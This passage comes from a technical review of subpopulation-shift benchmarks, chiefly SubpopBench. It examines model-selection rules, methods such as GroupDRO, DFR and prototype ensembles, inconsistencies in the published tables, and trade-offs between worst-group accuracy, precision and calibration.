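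Ye and colleagues also selected trained networks differently for the two groups of datasets, using training-domain validation for OfficeHome and the oracle rule for Colored-MNIST and CelebA. IRM's 30-point lead on Colored-MNIST therefore depends on access to images in which the correlation between color and label is reversed. IRM had no such lead in DomainBed under training-domain validation.

### Where other classifications disagree

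*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) measures covariate shift, a change in the images, and concept shift, a change in the rule that connects images to labels. For OfficeHome, it reports a covariate shift of 0.24 and a concept shift of 0.35 or 0.51, depending on the direction of the comparison. This seems to contradict OoD-Bench, which reports a correlation shift of 0.00 for the same dataset.

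The conflict comes from how Zhang and colleagues estimate the labelling rules. They train one network on two randomly chosen styles and a second on the remaining two, then test each network on both sets. If a network trained on photographs fails to recognise a drawing, the error counts as a difference in the labelling rule. The measure therefore mixes errors caused by unfamiliar appearance with real disagreement about labels.

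A theorem in the same paper provides a check on the estimates. Test error must be at least the larger concept shift minus the covariate shift and the training error. For OfficeHome, this would limit a network with no training error to about 73% accuracy on the test styles. Nguyen and colleagues reached 76.1%, although they trained on three styles instead of two. The high concept shift estimate therefore probably reflects how poorly the two networks transferred.

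*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) classifies datasets by how classes pair with values of the spurious attribute. In a one-to-one spurious correlation, each class goes with one attribute value in training, and the correlation becomes negative at test time. In a many-to-many correlation, a group of classes goes with a group of attribute values. For example, bulldogs and dachshunds might appear in deserts and jungles in training, while labradors and corgis appear on dirt and snow, and the two groups swap backgrounds at test time.

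Lynch and colleagues classify Colored-MNIST as both domain generalisation and a one-to-one correlation. They classify MetaShift as domain generalisation only, because it doesn't deliberately link environments to labels. Yang and colleagues instead classify MetaShift as a spurious correlation with nothing new at test time. Much of this disagreement depends on which MetaShift task each team means. Yang and colleagues used the indoor/outdoor task, where all four groups occur in training. The label "domain generalisation" fits the shelf task, but that task also has a strong cue, intended or not.

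MetaShift and Colored-MNIST both contain spurious correlations, but they differ in whether the shift changes only the inputs *X* or also the probability of each label given the complete input, *Y* | *X*. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examine this distinction in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They studied 169 pairs of training and test populations in tables of census and traffic data, all with accuracy losses of more than eight points. In about 80% of the pairs, changes in *Y* | *X* accounted for most of the loss. The researchers expect such changes to be rarer in human-labelled images, unless the labels are very noisy.

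Colored-MNIST has that kind of noise. The probability of label 1 for a red 7 drops from 94% in training to 25% at test time, so even a perfect model of the training data gives the wrong answer. In MetaShift, a cat is labelled a cat whether it is indoors or outdoors, so a perfect classifier would do well in every setting. By this criterion, MetaShift belongs with OfficeHome. The difference matters when choosing a method, because a network could in principle solve MetaShift by learning to recognise the animals better, whereas in Colored-MNIST it has to give up a cue that improves its predictions on the training data.

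### The benchmarks side by side

The table below describes each benchmark in its usual form. For the shelf task, it follows the version with both animals in the test set, as in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026). In Liang and Zou's original, every test photograph shows a dog, so the indoor cue is always wrong.

| Benchmark | What changes | Cue in training | The cue at test | What is unseen | Usual metric |
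|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | How often colour matches the label | Colour, right 80% or 90% of the time | Reverses | No colour, digit or group, only the reversed rate | Average accuracy, over three test domains in DomainBed or on the reversed one alone |
| OfficeHome | Picture style | None by design, though backgrounds may act as one | Unknown | One style, for all 65 classes | Average accuracy over the four hidden styles |
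| MetaShift, indoor/outdoor | Proportions of the four groups | Indoor or outdoor setting | Vanishes in the original balanced test set, but apparently persists in SubpopBench's version | Nothing | Worst-group accuracy |
| MetaShift, shelf | Objects and setting around the animal | Indoor furniture for cats, and often outdoor objects for dogs | Vanishes, because cats and dogs are both near shelves | The shelf context | Accuracy on dogs, or on whichever animal does worse |
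| SubpopBench, 12 datasets | Depends on the dataset | A marked spurious correlation in four datasets | Usually persists or weakens, with the rare groups scored separately | Attribute values, combinations or subclasses in three datasets | Worst-group accuracy |

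## How SubpopBench trains, tunes and selects models

SubpopBench puts 20 methods through the same steps on 12 datasets, so differences between its scores have fewer possible causes than differences between scores from separate papers. Yang and colleagues took most of these steps from DomainBed, but they usually choose between trained networks by accuracy on the worst group or the worst class, whereas DomainBed uses average accuracy. On four of the datasets, this change raises worst-group accuracy by more than ten points.

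### From photographs to a score

GroupDRO on MetaShift's cats and dogs goes through these steps:

1. Every method gets the same 2,276 training photographs, 349 validation photographs and 874 test photographs, all 224 pixels square.
2. Training starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. It runs for 5,000 steps, each on a batch of 64 to 128 photographs.
3. The code repeats this 16 times with random settings. It draws the learning rate from between 0.0001 and 0.01, the batch size from the range above, and GroupDRO's own step size from between 0.001 and 0.1.
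4. A selection rule compares the runs on the validation photographs and picks the best settings.
5. The code trains three more networks with those settings and different random seeds. The published score is their average on the test photographs, with a standard deviation.

Over 5,000 steps, the network processes each MetaShift photograph 140 to 280 times. This gives it many chances to memorise the exceptions to the indoor/outdoor cue, so the choice of when to stop training can matter.

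The number of steps depends on the dataset:

| Type | Dataset | Label | Attribute | Training examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Waterbirds | Land bird or water bird | Background | 4,795 | 5,000 |
| Images | CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 162,770 | 30,000 |
| Images | MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 2,276 | 5,000 |
| Images | ImageNetBG | 9 kinds of object | Background, unlabelled | 183,006 | 10,000 |
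| Images | NICO++ | 60 kinds of object | Six contexts, such as grass | 62,657 | 30,000 |
| Images | Living17 | 17 kinds of living thing | None defined | 39,780 | 30,000 |
| Text | CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Eight identities a comment may mention | 148,304 | 30,000 |
| Text | MultiNLI | How two sentences relate logically | Negation | 206,175 | 30,000 |
| Medical | MIMIC-CXR | X-ray with or without findings | Race and gender | 303,591 | 30,000 |
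| Medical | CheXpert | X-ray with or without findings | Race and gender | 167,093 | 20,000 |
| Medical | CXRMultisite | Pneumonia or not | Hospital | 338,134 | 20,000 |
| Medical | MIMICNotes | Death or survival, from clinical notes | Gender | 16,149 | 10,000 |

Yang and colleagues use BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, for the two text datasets, and a small three-layer network for the clinical notes. They train from scratch on Living17, presumably because its pictures come from ImageNet, and a network pretrained on ImageNet would already have been trained on the subclasses meant to be new at test time.

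Each method needs 19 networks per dataset (16 trials and three reruns), so a single pass over all methods and datasets requires 4,560 networks. The standard deviations cover only the three reruns, so unlike DomainBed's margins of error, they leave out the variation from drawing settings at random. With 16 trials, that variation can be considerable. If good settings fill a tenth of the search range, all 16 trials miss them 19% of the time, and if they fill a twentieth, 44% of the time. ERM has two settings to search on images and some methods have four, so 16 trials may tune ERM better than those methods.

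The code also reports several measures besides worst-group accuracy:

- Average accuracy counts every example equally, balanced accuracy every class and adjusted accuracy every group.
- Precision is the share of a model's "dog" answers that really are dogs. The F1 score combines it with the share of dogs that the model finds. Both come as an average over classes and as the value for the worst class.
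- AUROC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one.
- Expected calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

### What the methods change

The simplest remedies give small groups more weight in training. ReWeight weights each example's loss in inverse proportion to the size of its group. Waterbirds has 56 water birds on land and 3,498 land birds on land, so each water bird on land counts about 62 times as much as each land bird on land. ReSample aims for the same balance by drawing examples from small groups more often.

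GroupDRO sets the group weights during training. It minimises Σ q_g L_g, where L_g is the average loss on group g and q_g is that group's weight. At each step, it multiplies q_g by exp(η L_g) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With η at 0.01, if one group's loss stays one unit above another's, its weight relative to that other group doubles in about 70 steps. A large group can end up with most of the weight if it is the hardest, which never happens with ReWeight.

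JTT (short for "just train twice") looks for the difficult examples itself. It trains an ordinary network for between 20% and 80% of the steps and lists the training examples that this network gets wrong. It then trains a second network, giving the listed examples up to about 300 times as much weight. If the first network relies on a shortcut, its mistakes should mostly be the exceptions to it. But if the first network trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and leaves few on the list, so JTT needs careful tuning. *Just Train Twice* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, assumes no group labels in the training data but uses a small validation set with group labels to tune the settings.

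Classifier retraining (CRT) and deep feature reweighting (DFR) freeze the features of a network trained with ERM and retrain only its last layer on balanced data. The network may have learned features for both the animal and the background, and the last layer determines how much each counts. CRT retrains that layer on the training set with balanced classes, while DFR uses the validation set with balanced groups. DFR therefore learns from extra data that most competing methods use only for tuning, as *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) makes clear. Yang and colleagues describe only one validation set, so the code may also evaluate DFR's last layer on examples it was fitted to.

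Most of the other methods are variations on these ideas. Several adjust the loss for rare classes or difficult examples. IRM, CORAL and MMD instead encourage features that behave similarly across attribute values.

### Known and hidden attributes

Many of these methods need attribute labels, which are expensive to collect. Yang and colleagues therefore test three settings:

| Attributes in training | Attributes in validation | Selection rule |
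|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | Worst-group accuracy |
| Hidden | Known | Worst-group accuracy on validation data |
| Hidden | Hidden | Worst-class accuracy on validation data |

The main results come from the last setting, which the SubpopBench paper describes as the hardest and most realistic. IRM, CORAL and MMD cannot run without training attributes, so the main table has 17 methods instead of 20. GroupDRO, ReWeight and the other group-based methods still run, but treat each class as one group.

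For a spurious correlation, this can remove the point of the method. These are the shares of total weight that ReWeight gives each group in Waterbirds, calculated from the training counts:

| Group | Share of images | Share of weight, attributes known | Share of weight, attributes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 73.0% | 25% | 47.5% |
| Land birds on water | 3.8% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Water birds on water | 22.0% | 25% | 47.5% |
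| Water birds on land | 1.2% | 25% | 2.5% |

The background matches the bird for half the total weight when attributes are known, which makes it useless as a cue, but for 95% when they are hidden, the same as in the unweighted data. In the second case, balancing the classes even reduces the weight of land birds on water. The method still helps if the network performs poorly on water birds in general, but it does not discourage the network from relying on the background.

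LISA, which blends pairs of images to weaken the link between attribute and label, loses even more. Without attributes, it can only blend pairs chosen without regard to them, which makes it the same as Mixup, another of the 20 methods. The two have identical rows in the main table, including the standard deviations on all 12 datasets. Separate searches would be unlikely to match so exactly, particularly since the published search ranges for the blending parameter differ (0.1 to 10 for LISA, 1 to 10,000 for Mixup). Yang and colleagues probably ran one method and entered its results twice. The rows are therefore probably not two independent results, and LISA's row does not test what LISA was designed to do.

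On CelebA, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy falls from 89.0% with attributes known to 68.3% with attributes hidden, and LISA's falls from 86.5% to 57.8%. Methods that never use training attributes also lose accuracy, with ERM dropping from 62.6% to 57.6% and JTT from 70.0% to 48.3%, so some of the loss comes from model selection. JTT's training is the same in both cases, so most or all of its 22-point loss must come from choosing worse hyperparameters or a worse stopping point.

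Even when attributes are hidden, their distribution in the validation set can affect the results. On Waterbirds, every method's balanced accuracy equals its adjusted accuracy, as expected if each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water in the test set. The validation set probably has the same balance. If so, DFR retrains its last layer on data in which the background does not help predict the bird, even though it receives no background labels. This would explain why DFR scores 89.0% in the hidden setting while CRT, which retrains the same layer on the training set, scores 76.3%.

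Other papers do not always mean the same thing by "without group labels". *ProME* (2026) separates methods that use validation groups only to choose a model, such as JTT, from methods that also use them to fit part of the model, such as DFR. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's final network by worst-group accuracy, even if the method itself uses no group labels. Its MetaShift scores are therefore best compared with SubpopBench's results with known validation attributes, not with SubpopBench's main table.

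### Choosing when to stop

Yang and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost when the groups in the validation data are unknown. They trained networks with many of the methods, all without attribute labels, and recorded various validation measures throughout training. For each network, they found where each of 14 rules would have stopped training. They compared the worst-group test accuracy at that point with the best an oracle could have achieved by using the test results to choose when to stop.

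These are the average losses under three of the rules, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Highest worst-class accuracy | Highest balanced accuracy | Highest overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.4 | 1.3 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes | 0.1 | 2.3 | 19.9 |
| CelebA | 5.0 | 4.4 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 3.2 | 3.5 | 13.7 |
| CXRMultisite | 6.9 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| Waterbirds | 0.8 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| NICO++ | 5.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
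| MIMIC-CXR | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Living17 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| MultiNLI | 1.9 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| MetaShift | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 2.4 | 3.4 | 10.2 |

Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy gave the smallest average loss of all 14 rules and was best or tied for best on ten of the 12 datasets. Yang and colleagues call this rule surprisingly effective. It requires only class labels, so a researcher without attribute labels has little reason to use overall accuracy instead.

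However, the first four datasets in the table account for about 80% of the average advantage over overall accuracy. In each of them, the rarer class makes up less than a fifth of the training data. A model that neglects a rare class can still have high overall accuracy, but its worst-class accuracy will be low. On the other eight datasets, the average loss is about 2.5 points with worst-class accuracy and 4.8 with overall accuracy. The paper's main text covers only six datasets, including the first four, and the difference there is larger, with losses of 1.8 and 15.0 points.

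The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about neglected classes than about hidden groups. ImageNetBG and Living17 have no attribute labels, so their groups can only be their classes, and they provide no evidence about hidden groups.

The choice between the two rules hardly matters on MetaShift, where their results differ by only 0.4 points. The smallest test group has about 75 photographs, so misclassifying one more would change its accuracy by more than that.

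Even a very good rule would show some loss in this experiment, because the oracle picks the highest of many noisy test scores and part of its lead is luck. The losses also vary widely between networks. On CelebA, losses under the worst-class rule average 5.0 points, with a standard deviation of 6.3. Since a loss can't be negative, many networks must have had small losses and some must have had large ones.

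The table shows only the losses from choosing the stopping point. Yang and colleagues also compared full results, in which the settings were chosen too, with validation attributes known and hidden. Hiding the attributes lowered results by less than two points on average. This average again covers all the datasets, including those without a strong spurious correlation.

### When worst-class accuracy misleads

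Accuracy on a class is an average over the groups within it:

accuracy(*y*) = Σ P(*a* | *y*) × accuracy(*a*, *y*),

where the sum runs over the attribute values *a*. A group that makes up 5% of its class can therefore fail completely and lower the class's accuracy by only five points.

In the invented example of cats and dogs near the beginning, the classifier that relied on the background was right on 92.2% of all cats and 91.2% of all dogs, but on only 30% of indoor dogs. Suppose a second classifier ignored the background and was right on 85% of every group. Selecting by worst-class accuracy would favor the first classifier, by 91.2% to 85%, even though its worst-group accuracy is 55 points lower.

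The worst-class rule does even worse on Colored-MNIST. Colour predicts both classes equally well in the usual training domains, so the rule, like DomainBed's training-domain validation, picks a network that uses only colour and has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

The rule should therefore fail when the shortcut holds in the validation data as it does in training, exceptions are rare in every class, and the shortcut works about equally well for all classes. It should work when the worst group belongs to a class on which the network does poorly overall. It should also work when exceptions are common in the validation data, which may be why the loss on Waterbirds is only 0.8 points despite the dataset's strong background cue.

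CelebA falls in between. Its smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 training images, or about 6% of the blond class. A network that fails to learn blond hair at all will do badly on this class, and the rule will detect this. But a network that raised its accuracy on blond men from 50% to 100% would improve its accuracy on the class by less than three points, and a small drop in accuracy on blond women could cancel that gain.

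MetaShift's exceptions are more common within each class, but its validation set is small. The smallest group probably has about 30 photographs, so a single error changes that group's accuracy by more than three percentage points. Accuracy on the smaller class is measured on about 150. Knowing the attributes would let a researcher measure worst-group accuracy directly, but the estimate would be much noisier than class accuracy, so it may not lead to a better choice of model.

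One way around the problem is to infer groups from the behaviour of a trained network. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi and Asadollahzadeh (2024) automatically divide the validation data into environments in which attribute and label correlate to different degrees. They then choose the model with the best accuracy on its worst environment, and report worst-group accuracy close to the best available with group labels. The approach depends on the inferred environments separating the examples that break the correlation from the rest, whereas selection by worst-class accuracy involves no such separation.

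### Validation or test data?

Yang and colleagues describe the selection rule in two ways for the setting in which all attributes are known. In the appendix on network architectures, they say they select models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. In the appendix with the complete results, they say they use worst-group accuracy on the test set, as an oracle, to find the best performance each method could reach.

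Yang and colleagues evidently selected models both with the oracle and with validation data when all attributes are known. The chart of average scores on their conference poster has separate bars for the two rules, and their project website lists them in its description of the code as "OracleWorstAcc" and "ValWorstAccAttributeYes".

The published numbers are consistent with the statement that the complete known-attribute tables use the oracle. Seven of the methods (ERM, Mixup, CVaRDRO, JTT, LfF, Focal and LDAM) ignore attributes during training, so their scores in the known and hidden settings can differ only because of selection. Across Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, the known-attribute score is higher in 16 of the 21 comparisons and equal in the other five. Selection on validation data would probably have made it lower in a few.

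Users therefore can't count on reaching GroupDRO's 89.0% on CelebA, because its settings were chosen using test results. The 20.7-point drop when attributes are hidden combines the effects of losing training attributes, validation attributes and access to test results. In the complete results for the middle setting, where attributes are known only in validation, models were selected using validation data, so these results are a fairer guide to how much group labels help in that setting.

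The paper by Yang and colleagues was last revised in August 2023 and does not cover the thirteenth dataset on the website. Code derived from SubpopBench gives a further hint that this dataset is Colored-MNIST. In *Dataset Bias Analysis Framework*, the GitHub user skyve2012 adapted the suite for a 2025 paper by Shen and Zhao. The adapted version includes a coloured-digit dataset called "CMNISTV2", a name which suggests that the code already had a first version. The example commands include a switch that shows or hides attributes during training, so two people can run the same method on the same dataset under different settings. A "SubpopBench" score is hard to interpret unless its source states the switch setting and the selection rule.

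### Wrong labels and second shortcuts

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the effect of wrong labels. Other researchers have found mislabelled cats and dogs in MetaShift, and these errors could affect model selection as well as the final score. The smallest group has about 30 validation photographs, so a single wrong label there could lead to the selection of a worse network over a better one.

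SubpopBench also defines groups by one attribute per dataset, although photographs often contain several possible shortcuts. Earlier work cited in the paper found that making a network rely less on one shortcut can make it rely more on another. For example, a network chosen for its accuracy on indoor dogs and outdoor cats might have switched from relying on the setting to relying on collars and leads. SubpopBench would record that as an improvement, because no group in its version of MetaShift separates dogs with leads from dogs without them.

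## What SubpopBench found

With attribute labels hidden throughout, 12 of SubpopBench's 16 specialised methods beat ERM on average. The three with the highest averages are DFR, CRT and ReWeightCRT, a variant of CRT that weights the classes instead of resampling them. All three keep ERM's features and retrain only the last layer. These are the published scores, in per cent, for ERM and three other methods. They are worst-group accuracies except for Living17, where they turn out to be average accuracies:

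| Dataset | Types of shift | ERM | GroupDRO | ReWeightCRT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 69.1 | 73.1 | 76.3 | 89.0 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6 | 68.3 | 70.7 | 73.7 |
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 81.4 |
| CheXpert | Both imbalances | 41.7 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| NICO++ | Attribute generalisation, both imbalances | 35.0 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
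| Living17 | Attribute generalisation | 27.7 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 26.3 |
| Average of all 12 datasets | | 59.9 | 64.5 | 65.4 | 66.2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods help under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but hardly under attribute imbalance and not at all under attribute generalisation. The scores broadly fit this summary, but part of the pattern arises because the attributes are hidden, so most of the methods can balance only the classes.

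### Gains by type of shift

Four datasets contain a marked spurious correlation, and in three of them (Waterbirds, CelebA and CXRMultisite) one class is also much rarer than the other. The methods gain little on the fourth, MetaShift, probably because its cats and dogs are almost equally common, so balancing the classes changes little. A weak spurious correlation doesn't explain the small gains, because CelebA's is slightly weaker than MetaShift's (normalised mutual information of 0.11 against 0.13).

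ReWeightCRT's three-point lead on MetaShift also probably amounts to only two photographs. The worst group appears to have 65 test photographs, because the scores that stay the same across all three reruns, such as 81.5%, 83.1% and 84.6%, all correspond to whole numbers of photographs out of 65.

Attribute imbalance is the only type of shift in MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR. With attributes hidden, the best method beats ERM by only 0.4 points on MultiNLI and 0.1 on MIMIC-CXR. Again the classes are close to equal in size, so class balancing has little to correct. When the attributes are known, GroupDRO scores 76.0% on MultiNLI against ERM's 66.8%, and 74.4% on MIMIC-CXR against 68.9%. These scores are optimistic because both methods' settings were chosen using test results, but gaps of 9.2 and 5.5 points still suggest that the methods gained little with attributes hidden mostly because they lacked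 the labels they needed, not because they generally fail under attribute imbalance.

The evidence on attribute generalisation is limited because two of the three datasets cannot show whether some methods improve on ERM. ImageNetBG and Living17 have equally large classes and no attribute labels, so ReWeight and two closely related methods reduce to ERM on both, and their scores match ERM's to the last decimal.

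A different problem with NICO++ is that some of its test groups evidently contain very few photographs. CRT and ReWeightCRT both score 33.3% on the worst group, with no variation between runs. A group of 50 photographs can't produce that score, so the worst group must be smaller. Yang and colleagues aimed for 50 test photographs for each of the 360 combinations of class and context, which would make 18,000, but the test set has only 17,483. In a group of six, a single photograph changes accuracy by 17 points, far more than DFR's three-point lead over ERM.

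### Where DFR's lead comes from

DFR's average is 6.3 points higher than ERM's, but DFR beats ERM on only six of the 12 datasets. Its lead comes entirely from large gains on four of them: CheXpert (34.1 points), Waterbirds (19.9), CelebA (16.1) and CXRMultisite (10.7). On the other eight datasets, DFR averages 0.6 points below ERM. CRT's overall average, 66.1%, is almost the same as DFR's, and CRT beats ERM on nine datasets, so it may be the safer choice when the type of shift is unknown.

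The averages themselves need a correction, because three columns of the main table do not match the worst-group accuracies in the paper's appendix:

| Dataset | ERM, main table | DFR, main table | ERM, appendix | DFR, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMICNotes | 80.4 | 80.2 | 24.2 | 67.3 |
| CXRMultisite | 50.1 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Living17 | 27.7 | 26.3 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

The main table contains average accuracy over all classes for Living17. The other two columns may contain the lowest AUROC for any attribute value. If so, a network that recognised only the hospital would score about 50% on CXRMultisite, as ERM does.

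With the appendix values, ERM averages 49.2% and DFR 58.5%, so DFR's lead grows to 9.3 points. The lead still comes from four datasets, but MIMICNotes, where DFR gains 43.1 points, replaces CXRMultisite as one of them. On the other eight datasets, DFR averages 0.3 points below ERM.

On CXRMultisite, class balancing gets the model to predict the rare class, pneumonia, but seems to leave it dependent on a strong shortcut, the hospital. ERM is right on 98.3% of the X-rays only because it never predicts pneumonia. DFR, which balances the classes, does predict it, and balanced accuracy rises from 50.0% to 90.4%. But a rule based only on the hospital would also score about 90%, and DFR's worst-group accuracy of 0.6% suggests that its network has learned roughly that rule.

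### Balancing the features and the classifier separately

Yang and colleagues asked which part of a network needs correcting, because retraining only the last layer had been successful. They split each network into a feature extractor and a classifier, and trained each part in three ways: as in ERM, with groups balanced by resampling, or with groups balanced by reweighting. "Group" probably means class here, because the paper's results are for hidden attributes unless stated otherwise.

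The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points, averaged over the datasets assigned to each shift:

| Part balanced | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Classifier | +8.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Earlier work on DFR argued that ERM learns good enough features even when it relies on a shortcut, and that only the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. The first two columns support this. Balancing the classifier helps a lot, and balancing the features as well would add no obvious benefit.

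Yang and colleagues take the third column as evidence that ERM's features are not good enough under attribute imbalance. A gain of 1.1 points is weak evidence for that, because ERM's score on MultiNLI alone has a standard deviation of 2.3 points between reruns. Also, if the groups were classes, the classifier could not have corrected an imbalance between attributes.

The results with known attributes are a better test because DFR can then balance the groups when it retrains the last layer. It still reaches only 68.5% on MultiNLI and 68.9% on MIMIC-CXR, more than five points behind GroupDRO, which trains the whole network. This suggests a problem with the features, though DFR might instead be making poor use of adequate ones.

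Under attribute generalisation, neither kind of balancing helped. This result provides little evidence about the quality of ERM's features, because reweighting can't supply attribute values missing from the training data. Features learned another way, such as by pretraining on a larger dataset, might still help.

### Why precision and calibration got worse

Worst-group accuracy does not count the examples from other classes that a model wrongly assigns to the group's class. Across the trained models, Yang and colleagues found that higher worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower worst-class precision and larger calibration error. They call this a fundamental trade-off.

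CheXpert is a clear case. About 10% of its X-rays are clear, meaning that they show no findings. From the published accuracies one can work out roughly what happens to 1,000 X-rays:

| X-rays | Total | ERM labels as clear | GroupDRO labels as clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually clear | 100 | 47 | 79 |
| Actually with findings | 900 | 61 | 187 |
| All | 1,000 | 108 | 266 |

GroupDRO recognises 79 of the 100 clear X-rays, against 47 for ERM. But it also wrongly labels 126 more X-rays as clear than ERM does. The precision of the label "clear" falls from 47/108, or 44%, to 79/266, or 30%. (The published figures are 42.3% and 28.6%.) A doctor who trusted GroupDRO's "clear" label would miss findings in about 70% of the X-rays given that label.

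The drop is steep because clear X-rays are rare. If they were as common as the others, the same error rates would give a precision of 87% for ERM and 79% for GroupDRO.

Calibration gets worse for a related reason. Giving both classes equal weight makes a network behave as if half of all X-rays were clear, which multiplies the odds of "clear" by about nine. If an X-ray has a true 25% chance of being clear, the balanced network would raise its odds from 1 to 3 to 3 to 1, or 75%. GroupDRO's calibration error on CheXpert is 21.3%, against 5.0% for ERM. Dividing the odds by nine after training should repair much of this. The loss of precision is harder to avoid, because finding more of the clear X-rays with the same network means wrongly labeling more of the others as clear.

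GroupDRO may have done little more than move the decision threshold. On CheXpert it gains 33 points in worst-group accuracy, but its AUROC, which doesn't depend on any threshold, is 86.2%, against 85.4% for ERM. DFR's AUROC shows the same pattern on CelebA (98.2%, against 98.4% for ERM), and on MIMICNotes it falls from 85.2% to 81.0%. AUROC over a whole dataset can miss an improvement in a small group, so these results don't rule out real progress on blond men in CelebA. A claim of such progress would first need a comparison with ERM at a different threshold.

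On Waterbirds, DFR improves on ERM without a trade-off between these metrics. It raises worst-group accuracy by 19.9 points, worst-class precision from 60.7% to 78.3% and AUROC from 91.0% to 96.8%, and it cuts calibration error from 12.9% to 6.9%. The network has become better at telling the birds apart when the background is misleading. Calling the trade-off "fundamental" is therefore too strong. It is expected when a method improves worst-group accuracy by predicting a rare class more often, but it can disappear when the method relies less on a shortcut.

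Adjusted accuracy, the average of the group accuracies with each group weighted equally, rises with worst-group accuracy. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports the same relation in experiments that vary the training mix and keep the test set balanced. It also finds that the gap between the best and worst groups is smaller when adjusted accuracy is higher. Some of this is arithmetic, because the average includes the worst group. With four groups, a ten-point gain in the worst one raises the average by 2.5 points if the others don't change.

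### Diverse prototypical ensembles

The most direct follow-up comes from To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, who used nine of the 12 datasets with SubpopBench's own splits. Their method, DPE, freezes ERM's features and replaces the last layer with 15 small classifiers. Each has one prototype per class, a learned point in the space of features, and gives class *y* a probability proportional to

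exp(−*s* ‖*f*(*x*) − *p_y*‖),

where *f*(*x*) is the image's feature vector and *p_y* the prototype, both scaled to length 1, and *s* is a learned constant. The final prediction averages all 15. A penalty discourages prototypes of the same class from resembling one another, and each classifier trains on a different class-balanced sample. The hope is that one prototype for "land bird" will settle near birds in forests and another near birds on beaches, without anyone labelling the backgrounds.

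To and colleagues ran DPE on SubpopBench's ERM networks and on ERM networks of their own, which they trained with more varied images and, by their account, for longer. These are the worst-group accuracies they list, in per cent, without group labels:

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | ERM + DPE | New ERM | New ERM + DPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 77.9 | 94.1 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 73.7 | 81.9 | 66.5 | 84.6 |
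| MetaShift | 82.1 | 81.4 | 84.1 | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 64.4 | 69.9 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 66.5 | 70.9 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 75.8 | – | 75.6 | 76.8 |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 74.4 | 87.9 | 86.4 | 88.1 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 38.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Living17 | 48.0 | – | 54.0 | 53.3 | 63.0 |

About half of the total improvement comes from the new networks. Averaged over the nine datasets, ERM scores 60.0%, the new ERM 67.7% and the new ERM with DPE 75.6%. On CheXpert, the new ERM alone gains 34 points, but its average accuracy drops from 88.6% to 79.4%. SubpopBench's class-balanced methods have almost exactly the same gain and drop, so the new "ERM" probably balanced the classes in some way.

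DPE doesn't quite follow SubpopBench's rules, either. It trains its prototypes on validation data, which most of the suite's methods use only for tuning. In their paper, To and colleagues also describe choosing its settings by worst-group accuracy, which would require group labels unless they meant worst-class accuracy. DFR is the fairest comparison because it also fits its last layer to validation data. DPE scores higher on all seven datasets with results for both, by an average of 7.1 points. That is good evidence that an ensemble of prototypes makes better use of ERM's features than a single retrained layer.

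The gains vary by type of shift and are largest and most convincing on Waterbirds and CelebA. On MetaShift, DPE scores 84.1%, just below ReWeightCRT's 85.1%, a difference of less than one photograph. Group labels matter more on MetaShift, where DPE with labelled validation data reaches 87.9% on SubpopBench's network and 91.7% on the new one.

On MultiNLI, which has attribute imbalance, DPE uses group labels and SubpopBench's frozen ERM features to get 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that GroupDRO gets by training the whole network. DFR's score of 68.5% evidently understated the quality of ERM's features. The DPE result weakens the argument that attribute imbalance requires new features, at least on this dataset.

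To and colleagues also report progress on attribute generalisation, but each of the three datasets gives a reason for caution:

- On NICO++, the combinations of class and context missing from the training set do appear in the validation set, where DPE trains its prototypes. They are no longer unseen, and the worst group may contain only a handful of photographs.
- On Living17, the ERM baseline is 48.0%, whereas SubpopBench's network scores 5.7% on its worst class. To and colleagues probably started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which had already encountered the supposedly new subclasses. The 63.0% also depends on one setting, the temperature. The other three values they tried gave between 55.3% and 58.7%, much closer to the new ERM's 53.3%.
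- On ImageNetBG, DPE adds 11.1 points to SubpopBench's network but only 1.7 to the new one. Better ordinary training achieved most of the same gain.

### A correction in a few directions

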